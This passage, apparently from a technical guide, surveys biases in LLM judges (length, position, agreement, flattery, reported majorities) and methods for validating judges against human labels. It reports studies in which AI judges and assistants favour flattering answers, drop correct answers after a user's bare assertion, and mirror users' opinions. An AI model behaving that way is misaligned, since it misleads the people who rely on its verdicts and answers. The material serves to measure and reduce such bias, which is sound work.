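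*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compared judges with people on long answers to questions. GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs, and in 248 of them (59%) it chose the longer answer while people preferred the concise one. Whether this shows a bias toward length depends on how often people chose the concise answer overall. If they chose the longer one in 70% of pairs, as on MT-Bench, random mistakes would mostly favor the concise answer, and 59% would be strong evidence of a preference for length. If they usually chose the concise one, random mistakes alone could produce the 59%.

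Judges don't reward every kind of extra text. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt) tested five judges, including o3 and GPT-oss 120B, on questions with known answers. When both answers were correct or both were wrong (60% of pairs), the judges relied on superficial features. In these pairs, repetitive text reduced the probability of preferring an answer from 81% to 29%. The effect disappeared when only one answer was correct. A test that pads answers by repeating sentences could therefore find the opposite of verbosity bias, because it would measure the penalty for repetition.

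### A judge that slightly preferred shorter answers

Puech and colleagues found a small preference for shorter answers when gpt-6-luna played students comparing tutors' answers. They held the student's profile and the pair of tutoring styles fixed, then measured how the verdict changed with the ratio of the two answers' word counts. For each standard deviation of extra length on a logarithmic scale, an answer's log-odds of winning fell by 0.09 to 0.16. In an otherwise even pair, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 46–48% of the time.

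Without those controls, the judge chose the longer answer in 44–52% of pairs. One of the six tutors was deliberately concise, so this range combines the effects of length and style.

Part of the preference may come from the roles gpt-6-luna played. Some student profiles specify a preferred answer length, so a judge playing a student who likes short answers should choose them. The answers were also fairly similar in length, with a median of 107 words for the concise tutor and medians between 147 and 169 for the others, so the experiment can't show how the model would treat an answer padded to nearly three times its length. Newer judges may have less verbosity bias, but testing that would require giving gpt-6-luna padded answers without a student role.

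### What human votes teach a judge

The longer MT-Bench answers may have been better, so the 70% figure doesn't prove that people are biased toward length. Length is still a useful shortcut for predicting these human choices, because a program that always picks the answer with more words would match about 70% of them. The 21 judges matched 79–85%.

Overall agreement can't distinguish a judge that uses this shortcut from one that doesn't. Suppose judge A matches people on 80% of pairs whether they chose the longer or the shorter answer. Judge B matches them on 95% of pairs where they chose the longer answer and only 45% where they chose the shorter one. Both reach 80% overall:

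$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.45 = 0.80$$

On a set where people chose the longer answer in half the pairs, judge A would still score 80%, but judge B would drop to 70%. Reporting separate scores for pairs where people chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one would also show the difference.

A judge trained to predict these votes can take the same shortcut by learning that longer answers usually win, and a model trained against that judge can then learn to write longer answers. Consistent with this, Dubois and colleagues found that the largest drops on their leaderboard after controlling for length were among open models trained on preferences. One such model, whose answers were more than twice as long as those of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while that version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

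### Why swapping and rewording don't help

Averaging over both orders cancels most of a position bias but not a length bias, because the same answer is longer in both orders. Suppose the longer answer is worse by 0.2 log-odds, and the judge favors the longer answer by 0.5 and the first position by 0.4. The log-odds for the longer answer are 0.7 when it comes first and −0.1 when it comes second. The average is 0.3, which still favors the worse answer.

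As with position bias, averaging over reworded instructions cancels a preference for length only if some wordings make the judge favor shorter answers. Combining models can reduce the preference when only some of them have it. The average over Soumik's five judges is +0.18, which is less than half of Llama's +0.44 but further from zero than GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's score.

### Matching lengths and changing the instruction

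Making the answers equally long removes most of the opportunity for length bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* did this with four models' summaries of 200 news articles. Among the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons. The team required each summary to be about 10% as long as its article. When the models were only asked for a word count, 7–60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within a tenth of the target. A program therefore counted the words and sent each summary back until it fit, and this worked for all but 4 of the 800 summaries.

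After this, the longer summary won about 57% of the time. Winners were now only about one word longer than losers on average, so length can hardly explain the remaining preference. The drop from 74% to 57% isn't a direct measure of bias, because cutting a summary also removes information and the study has no human verdicts to show how much of the original preference was justified.

Bellibatlu and colleagues left the answers unchanged and selected MT-Bench pairs so that people preferred the longer answer in exactly half of them. If one half is harder to judge than the other, a judge with no length bias can still look biased. In an earlier version of the set, people were unanimous on 16% of pairs in one half and 54% in the other. The final version also matches the halves on the number of votes and the size of the majority, with 49 unanimous pairs in each.

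Telling the judge explicitly how to treat length is easier, but there is little evidence on how well it works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the judge to penalize unnecessary length, but doesn't test this advice. The standard MT-Bench instruction has told judges to ignore length since 2023, but none of the studies above compares the same judge with and without such a line. A strong penalty might also make the judge prefer answers that leave out something important, so any test should include answers that are longer because of useful detail as well as answers that are padded.

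Alternatively, the guide suggests cutting all answers to a fixed length before judging. In Soumik's truncated pairs, judges nearly always noticed that the cut answer was incomplete, so if the limit removes only one answer's conclusion, the verdict may depend on where the cut falls.

Length can also be confused with formatting, because long answers often contain more headings and lists. Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with net preferences of 0.40 to 0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73–97% for those four judges. A study that matches length but not formatting can therefore leave a larger bias uncorrected. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression can include other features in the same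 way as length, so one model could adjust for both length and formatting.

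## Do judges reward agreement and flattery?

Many judges tested in 2024 and 2025 rewarded agreement and flattery. Three leading judges chose an answer that agreed with or praised the user over a matched plain answer in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. Judges from that period also often changed their verdicts to match a reported majority, though ordinary LLM judges of late 2026 rarely do.

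Sycophancy in judges can mean two behaviors, which need different tests and remedies. A judge that *follows opinions* changes its verdict when its prompt contains someone's view, such as a claim that most people prefer answer B. Researchers measure this by showing the judge the same pairs with and without the view, and counting how many more verdicts change than when they repeat the same prompt. A judge that *prefers agreement* favors the answer that sides with the person who asked the question, even when nobody has told the judge what to choose. Measuring this requires pairs of answers that differ only in agreement or praise, and human verdicts on the same pairs for comparison.

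### When a user objects

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compares how models treat the same rival answer in a conversation and in a side-by-side comparison. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the study used questions on which another model had given a different answer. The original answer was right about half the time, and the rival was right in the rest. One question asks which fallacy a sarcastic reply commits. Llama 4 Maverick answered "appeal to indignation", and the rival answer was "horse laugh" (option C).

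In one version, the model saw both answers with their reasoning and chose which was more accurate. In the others, the model first gave its own answer, and a user then proposed the rival answer. The table shows how often the models accepted the rival answer, averaged over all eight models.

| How the rival answer appeared | Accepted overall | Accepted when the original was right | Accepted when the original was wrong |
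|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the original | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| User gives the full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| User gives only the answer, in a formal request to assess it | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

A blunt assertion with no argument was the most persuasive, and the models accepted it three times out of four even when their original answer was right. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the original answer is right. If it is right 60% of the time and the acceptance rates stay the same, the side-by-side comparison raises accuracy by about 4 points (0.4 × 55.7 − 0.6 × 31.1), and the blunt assertion lowers it by about 8.

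Putting the rival answer in a conversation changes both who proposes it and where it appears, since it now comes last. The effect also didn't appear in every model. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the full reasoning more often when it came from a user (86.0% of cases) than when the same text was shown side by side (56.5%), but GPT-4o mini did the reverse (37.6% from a user and 46.1% side by side).

The experiment starts from a model's own answer to a question, so it doesn't show how often a judge would reverse its verdict on two answers after an objection. Until someone measures that, it seems safest to follow Kim and Khashabi's advice to users and present the disagreement as a fresh evaluation in a new session.

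### A reported majority

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges for bandwagon bias, the tendency to side with a majority. For 150 answer pairs from preference datasets, it added a sentence to the instruction claiming, for example, that 90% of people believe one answer is better. The table shows how often each judge kept its original verdict.

| Judge | Same prompt repeated | Majority claim added | Difference |
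|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 61.0% | 30.5 points |
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 68.8% | 21.8 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 63.8% | 21.8 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 69.0% | 19.4 points |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 71.0% | 19.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 79.1% | 13.4 points |

Claude 3.5 was the most resistant of the six to biases in general, but the least resistant to this one. The measure counts any change of verdict, so on its own it doesn't prove that the judges moved toward the majority.

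Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) show in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that judges move toward the choice attributed to a majority. The majority was always said to favor the wrong choice, and accuracy fell for all five judges on all four preference datasets. GPT-4o lost 4 to 11 points and Llama 3.3 lost 28 to 56. On multiple-choice questions about facts, the average loss was at most 4 points, probably because the judges could check the answer.

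In the paper's results, reasoning seems to help somewhat on preference data, although the paper concludes that reasoning models are no more robust than others. Across four datasets and two pairs of related models, one with a reasoning stage and one without, the reasoning model lost less accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons. On one dataset, for example, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73% to 37%, while DeepSeek-V3, the related model without a reasoning stage, fell from 70% to 25%.

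Newer judges are much less swayed by claims about what the majority prefers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran the test in October 2026 with 439 pairs, each time claiming that a majority of 60% to 90% preferred the worse answer. For five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, adding the claim changed only 1 to 6 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the question without it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Ye and colleagues call ChatGPT, the figure was 15. That is lower than in the original test, so differences between the tests explain part of the apparent progress. But the newer judges also did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same test, which shows a real improvement.

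Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which are mostly language models that developers have adapted to return a probability for each option without writing any text. The improvement did not carry over to two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B. Used as an ordinary judge, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, while Perplexity Decider and Clef, the two models built on it, changed 26 and 27. The difference could come from the adaptation, the missing explanation or the way the verdict is read, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

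If 90% of people really prefer answer B, that is good evidence that B is better, and a sensible judge should take it into account. The judges in these tests had no way to tell that the claims were false, so one could argue that following the majority wasn't a bias. But people usually use a judge because nobody has collected human opinions yet, so its verdict is only useful if it adds information to whatever claim is in the prompt.

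A single person's opinion may work the same way. Lukassen and colleagues cite a test in which adding one observer's opinion changed 12.1% of the answers of Jev, a decision model, while adding two unrelated sentences changed 4.6%. None of the studies above told an LLM judge which of two answers the user preferred, although this is probably how opinions most often get into real judging prompts.

### Two answers that differ in agreement

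Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested directly whether judges prefer agreement. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote that version to remove the sycophancy. The judges compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

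Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, while the majority of three human raters chose it in about 50%. With 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap is too large to be chance.

This is the strongest evidence that judges reward agreement more than people do, but it has two limits. The sycophantic answers both agree with the user and praise them (one says "You're absolutely right" and calls the question insightful), so we can't tell which of the two the judges favored. The judges also date from 2024 and early 2025, and Lukassen and colleagues' rerun didn't test agreement with the user. A judge that has learned to ignore reported majorities may still favor flattering answers.

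A general preference for warm language doesn't explain the result. Ye and colleagues found that judges tended to choose answers less often when they were rewritten in an emotional tone, though a cheerful tone had the smallest effect. Lukassen and colleagues found that this bias against emotional language was no weaker in the judges of 2026.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models, which score one answer at a time and whose scores developers use as the reward when training other models. The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did. That might be because they learned from human choices, or because they score answers separately, which made judges less sensitive to flattering rewrites in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment. But they disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs. Two raters choosing at random would disagree on 50%, so the reward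 models matched people poorly on individual pairs despite the similar overall rate.

Reward models can switch from preferring a correct answer to preferring a wrong one when the user suggests the wrong answer in the question. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added a line such as "I think the answer is …" to questions and compared the scores of two candidate answers. Among cases where the reward model had originally preferred the correct answer, the suggestion reversed its preference in 11.7% to 86.9%, depending on the model and dataset. The paper then tried to remove this tendency by deleting a direction associated with agreement from the model's internal representations. This cut the reversal rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model and dataset, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for another.

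### Can judges recognize sycophancy?

Judges recognize sycophantic answers fairly well when asked to look for them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o read 300 replies to people describing their own conduct and labeled whether each reply suggested that the person had done something wrong. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of replies (kappa of 0.63). The annotators agreed with each other on 75.2%.

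Other tests give similar results:

- In *PersistBench* (2026), a judge matched human labels of acceptable and sycophantic replies in 78% of 50 cases, but gave exactly the same score as the human in only 54%.
- In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on at least one of three labels in 20–23% of cases, and a third model had to break the tie.
- In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), the ratings of four models rose steadily across answers written to be more and more validating.

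In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model's labels of conversations matched human raters' labels 79.0% of the time, while the raters' labels matched each other 72.9% of the time. The paper shows that these figures would fit a model that is right 93% of the time and raters who are right 84%, since 0.93 × 0.84 + 0.07 × 0.16 ≈ 0.79. The calculation assumes that the model and the raters make independent mistakes.

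These studies don't show that a judge will mark sycophancy down when asked only which answer is better. GPT-4o detected sycophancy well in one of them, but it was also one of the three judges that favored sycophantic answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. The tasks were different, and the results are compatible because a judge can notice that an answer flatters the user and still count the flattery as friendly or helpful. Nobody has yet asked the same judge both which answer is sycophantic and which is better for the same pairs.

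A judge told to penalize sycophancy could also penalize empathy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a questionnaire for rating conversations and found that people who perceive an answer as empathetic also tend to perceive it as sycophantic. Ratings from three LLMs showed the same pattern.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

People reward agreement and flattery slightly in most of the recent data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human choices. The next table compares the grades of the chosen and rejected answers. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out pairs with equal grades.

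| Collection | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Share choosing the more agreeable answer when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (website visitors) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Agreement is often the right response, as when a user states something true, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked separately at claims that call for correction. The results varied by collection. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Arena visitors chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

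These figures are a concern for anyone who trains or tests a judge on Arena votes, because a judge that matched those votes perfectly would also prefer answers that agree with invalid moral claims. Over the whole collection, though, agreement is a weaker shortcut than length was on MT-Bench, since always picking the more agreeable answer would match only 59% of the Arena choices where the two answers differ in agreeableness.

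The two kinds of evidence on people are roughly consistent. People who rated Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched answers showed no clear preference for the more agreeable one, and ordinary preference data show a weak preference for it. In ordinary data, the more agreeable answer may also be better in other ways.

### Does training on human approval cause it?

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that models learn it from human feedback, much as they can learn to write longer answers. If people choose agreeable answers a little too often, training on their choices can strengthen this preference, and the model may then favor agreeable answers when it acts as a judge.

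Sharma, Tong and colleagues made this case in 2023 after finding sycophancy in five AI assistants. They showed that people, and models trained to predict people's preferences, often chose well-written sycophantic answers. Later work often repeated this explanation without testing it against earlier stages of training.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran that test on three open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. They measured how often the models gave up correct answers under pressure, sided with a user's opinions and protected a user's self-image. On average, the versions trained on example answers but not yet on preferences were as sycophantic as the finished models. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

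Even the base models, which were trained only to predict text, sided with the user's stated opinion in 71–72% of cases, where 50% would be neutral. This makes sense, since a text that opens with someone's views often goes on to support them.

The result weakens the usual explanation but doesn't refute it. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of their training examples, so human approval could have affected the small models indirectly. The study also measures what models write to users, not how they judge.

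The judge's instructions may also lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness penalized answers that "challenge the user's position". The team then trained a small Llama model against judges using criteria for 20 values they chose as likely to reward sycophancy. The resulting models agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favored the opposite of each value. For 20 values picked at random, the difference went in both directions. The effect is small, but it shows that harmless-sounding criteria can reward agreement.

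### Hiding the opinion from the judge

Deleting an opinion from the prompt is the surest way to stop a judge from following it. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends this for majority opinions, and the same applies to votes, earlier verdicts and notes about which answer the user liked. A separate model call can help find these opinions. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to look for bias in judging prompts, it identified every claim about majority opinion, and Claude 3.5 identified 92%.

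Warning the judge about bias is less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried telling the judge to avoid bias, showing it examples of unbiased judging, and asking it to reflect on its verdict. In the best cases, these gave improvements of 19%, 27% and 10% respectively on preference data.

Authors' names should also be removed from the answers. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a test that attributes the answers in a pair to a human, an expert, an LLM or an unknown author, then checks whether the verdict changes and whether the judge's explanation mentions the label. Lukassen and colleagues labeled the worse answer with the name of a famous model and the better one with the name of a weak model. These labels biased three of the eight decision models but none of the LLM judges from 2026.

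Worked examples in the prompt can also bias a judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge accepted or rejected single answers after seeing a few sample verdicts. When most of the samples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 20–30 percentage points higher than people's. An equal majority of rejections had no such effect. In pairwise judging, the examples could be balanced between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, though nobody has tested whether an imbalance matters there.

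An opinion inside the user's question is harder to hide, because the judge needs to see the question. One option is to rewrite the question neutrally or in the third person. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) measures sycophancy in a similar way. It first has a model evaluate someone's conduct or opinion without addressing that person, then compares this evaluation with the model's direct reply to them. But rewriting the question can remove information that matters, and it doesn't change an answer that opens by praising the user.

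### What sampling can and can't remove

Suppose one answer corrects the user and the other agrees. The correction is better by 0.4 log-odds, but the judge favors agreement by 0.6. A note in the prompt that the user prefers the agreeing answer adds another 0.5 to that bias. The table shows how often the better answer wins if all other errors are independent between calls.

| Design | Log-odds for the correction | One call | Majority of 101 calls |
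|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt includes the user's preference | −0.7 | 33% | under 1% |
| No prompt includes it | −0.2 | 45% | 16% |
| Judge with neither bias | +0.4 | 60% | 98% |

Rewording the instruction doesn't help in the first row if every version repeats the user's preference. It helps to remove the preference, or to balance it by naming one answer as the user's favorite in half the prompts and the other answer in the rest. If the pull is equally strong in both directions, balancing cancels it. The average of +0.3 and −0.7 is −0.2, the same as when the user gives no opinion.

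Averaging over neutral wordings may not remove judges' preference for agreement, however many wordings are used, and the same is true of their preference for length. Some wordings might weaken the preference for agreement, as the experiment with grading criteria suggests. Mixing models looks no more promising on current evidence, since all three LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored the sycophantic answers.

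If a team samples personas by describing the user and asking the judge to choose as that user would, the description can reintroduce opinions that the team had removed from the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models as assistants and found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all of them, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase came from the match between the profile and the question, not the extra text.

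Nogueira and colleagues tested whether assistants have their own opinions or mirror the user's. They had simulated users who agreed, disagreed or were undecided discuss 38 contested topics with 13 assistants. A model has its own opinion if it takes the same side with all three users, and is mirroring if it takes each user's side. The median rate of mirroring was 50% when the users asked for the assistant's opinion and 79% when they argued their case.

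The same design would work for pairwise judging, by giving a judge the same pairs under personas with opposite views and checking whether its verdicts follow the persona. Averaging over opposite personas might cancel the opinions they introduce, but it would leave any preference for agreement that the judge has under all of them. No study has yet measured either effect of personas on pairwise verdicts.

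## How is a judge tested against held-out human comparisons?

Researchers test a judge on pairs that played no part in designing or tuning it. People pick an item from each pair, and the researchers count how often the judge picks the same one. On some tasks the best judges now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. But the test can't detect a bias that the people and the judge share.

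### Why agreement among judges isn't enough

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, because judges with the same bias give the same wrong verdict wherever the bias outweighs the difference in quality. A judge's agreement with itself doesn't show that it is right either. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge assessing AI agents on the benchmark tau2-bench agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. These figures don't show whether the judge or the benchmark is wrong, but running the judge repeatedly would not have revealed that they disagree.

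Having people label only the cases where two judges disagree saves work but misses the errors the judges share. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) used a better design. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 assessed 3,000 answers from financial language models and agreed on 91.6% of them. One of the paper's authors then labeled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreed cases without seeing either verdict. With the two groups weighted by how common they were, DeepSeek matched the author on 91.4% of answers. Where the judges disagreed, the author agreed with DeepSeek about three fifths of the time. These figures imply that both judges were wrong on about 6% of the cases where they agreed, and that these shared errors made up about 60% of DeepSeek's errors.

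### The procedure

1. Draw the pairs from the intended use. A judge that will compare two versions of a tutoring program needs pairs of tutoring answers, with as many close pairs as it will meet in practice. A benchmark on another subject is a poor substitute, since judges' ranks changed greatly between benchmarks in Norman and colleagues' study.
2. Collect several human verdicts on each pair. The raters should work independently, with the same criterion as the judge and the answers in random order. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict or know which system wrote which answer.
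3. Fix the whole set-up before anyone opens the human labels. This includes the exact model version, the wording, any examples or personas in the prompt, the order of the answers, the number of calls and the rule for combining them. It also includes the rules for ties, unreadable outputs and careless raters.
4. Run the judge and compare its verdicts with the labels once.
5. Repeat the test on fresh pairs when any part of the set-up changes.

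A judge should be tested on the verdict that the final claim depends on. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) combines several judge decisions into each label. It notes that most of the decisions could be right while the combined label is wrong, so it had raters check the final labels. For opinion fuzzing, this means testing the combined verdict of all 20 or 400 calls, not a typical single call. Two of the study's six raters were LLMs, and the paper reports their agreement with the judge separately from that of the four people. This separation matters because LLM raters may make the same mistakes as the judge.

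Small changes can require a new test of the judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, changing only the mix of sample verdicts in the prompt raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. A change in the systems being evaluated can also require a new test. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 5.5 after collecting its validation sample, so it checked the judge on 21 responses from the new model. Norman and colleagues add that providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, which is a reason to repeat the test occasionally even when nothing seems to have changed.

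### What leaks when the same labels do two jobs

If a team tries ten wordings, keeps the one that agrees best with the human labels and reports that agreement, the figure will be too high. The team used those labels to choose the wording, which scored best partly by chance on those particular pairs.

If ten wordings would each match people on 75% of pairs in the long run, the agreement measured for each on 100 pairs has a standard error of about 4 points. The best of the ten would score about 82% on average if their sampling errors were independent. Wordings given to the same model make many of the same errors, so the best score usually overstates agreement by less than this. With a correlation of 0.5 between the wordings' scores, the best would average about 80%. In both cases, its expected agreement on new pairs would still be 75%.

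In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), DeepSeek agreed much less with human labels on held-out texts than on the texts used to tune its prompt. The researchers labeled 540 texts for faithfulness to the input data and repeatedly adjusted the prompt to bring DeepSeek's ratings closer to their labels. They also labeled 108 texts that they kept out of the tuning. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.555 on the tuning set and 0.350 on the held-out set. With the same prompt, Kimi K3 scored 0.712 and 0.711. Its score may have held steady because the researchers had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek's outputs rather than Kimi's.

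The team chose Kimi as its main judge after seeing the held-out results for five set-ups. This is a mild leak, since the team used the same labels to choose the judge and to measure it. Strictly, the final figure should come from a third set of labels.

Labels can leak even when nobody tunes the judge on them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, warn that models may have seen public datasets such as MT-Bench during training. Decisions about the human data can also inflate the result. In *ProactBench* (2026), excluding one crowdworker under a quality rule raised kappa from 0.48 to 0.50. This was legitimate because the team had registered the rule in advance. Choosing whom to exclude after seeing the results would have given the team more chances to raise the score.

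### Raw agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench for all 21 judges, counting a kappa of 1 as 100 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, with 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues recommend treating kappa as the main result, judging each pair in both orders, running each test at least three times, and using two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

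Part of the MT-Bench gap comes from ties, which only the kappas seem to include. GPT-4's agreement with experts in Zheng and colleagues' study, 85% without ties and 66% with them, helps separate this effect from chance agreement. If first, second and tie are equally likely, 66% agreement gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.66 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.49$$

which is close to the kappas of Norman and colleagues' best judges. By this estimate, including the ties accounts for about 19 points of the gap and chance agreement for about 17. Reports should therefore calculate both figures on the same pairs.

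Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one label is much more common than the others. If one rater gives every item the same label and the other gives it to almost every item, kappa is 0. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* reports several kappas of 0 for this reason, despite high agreement. Randomizing which answer comes first can mostly avoid this problem in pairwise tests.

### Agreement between people

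A kappa of 0.5 is close to the agreement between human experts on MT-Bench. In the sample that Calderon and colleagues used, experts agreed with each other on 66% of pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. The best judges agree with the experts about as closely as the experts agree with each other, so a much higher score would be hard to reach on these labels.

The human baseline needs enough data to be useful. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) compared its judge with people on 152 items, only 30 of which had labels from two people. On those 30, kappa was 0.395 between the people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the judge. The paper concludes that unclear cases, not a systematic failure of the judge, caused most of the errors. With 30 items, the margin of error for each kappa is about 0.3, which is too large to establish this. Even an exact match wouldn't rule out a bias that the judge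 and the people share.

If a judge is scored against the majority vote of several people, the right baseline is how often a person matches a majority that doesn't include that person. Agreement between two people is too low a baseline, because a majority is less noisy than an individual. Suppose each person picks the better answer 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree on 68% of pairs, but a fourth person agrees with the majority of three others on 74%. A judge that matches the majority on 74% of pairs is therefore no better than a typical person.

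### Breaking the results down

Overall agreement can hide a bias that affects only some pairs. The table lists useful ways to split the pairs.

| Split the pairs by | Possible sign of a bias |
|---|---|
| Position of the answer that people chose | Agreement is much higher when that answer comes first, or when it comes second |
| Length of the answer that people chose, compared with the other | Agreement falls when people chose the much shorter answer |
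| Whether the prompt contains a user's opinion, and whether people chose the answer that agrees with it | Agreement falls when people chose the answer that corrects the user |

It also helps to split the pairs by how clear the human majority was, because results on easy pairs don't apply to close ones. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), several models could distinguish expert-recommended articles from others, but did much worse at reproducing the experts' finer ratings.

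A judge may agree less with people on one group of items because those items are harder for everyone, not because the judge is biased. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, had three people label 200 responses for each of five ways of framing a request. Agreement was lowest for covert requests, both among the people and between the people and the judges. It would be more worrying if the judges agreed less with people while people still agreed with each other. Each group also needs enough items to measure agreement. ProactBench had only about four items for each combination of model and situation, too few to estimate a kappa for each model.

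### The alternative annotator test

None of these figures gives a rule for deciding whether a judge can replace human raters. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to provide one. The test needs at least three people to label the same set of about 50 to 100 items.

Suppose experts A, B and C compare 100 pairs. The test sets A aside and checks how well A and the judge each match B and C. Say they do equally well on 70 pairs, A does better on 16 and the judge does better on 14. The judge is then at least as good as A on 84% of pairs, and A is at least as good as the judge on 86%. The judge wins against A if

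$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{A}} - \varepsilon$$

where the two values of ρ are these percentages and ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human labels. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The inequality has to hold with statistical confidence, which a t-test measures. In this example the judge trails by 2 points, and the data easily rule out a deficit of 20, so it wins.

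The test then does the same for B and C and corrects for making three comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

If A had done better on 25 pairs and the judge on 15, the judge would trail by 10 points. That is within the allowance, but the judge would still lose, because 100 pairs aren't enough to rule out a true deficit of 20 points (p ≈ 0.06). A loss can therefore mean that the sample was too small. Because of the allowance, a pass doesn't show that the judge is as good as an expert.

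Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. GPT-4o came closest to the experts on MT-Bench, matching the majority on 68% of items and doing at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77%. The average item had labels from only two experts, so setting one aside usually left a single expert as the reference. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement among people makes the test hard to pass, so this result is weak evidence that the models were worse than the experts.

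### When different people label different pairs

Preference data often come from many people who each label a few pairs, and the original test can't handle such data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to this case. For each item, it draws three human labels at random and replaces one with the judge's label. It then compares agreement in the mixed group with agreement in the all-human group, and repeats this on many random resamples of the items.

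The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several raters and missing labels. By default, the judge passes if the resamples show with 95% confidence that

$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} > \alpha_{\text{human}} - 0.1\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

If people have an alpha of 0.40, for example, the mixed group must reliably stay above 0.34.

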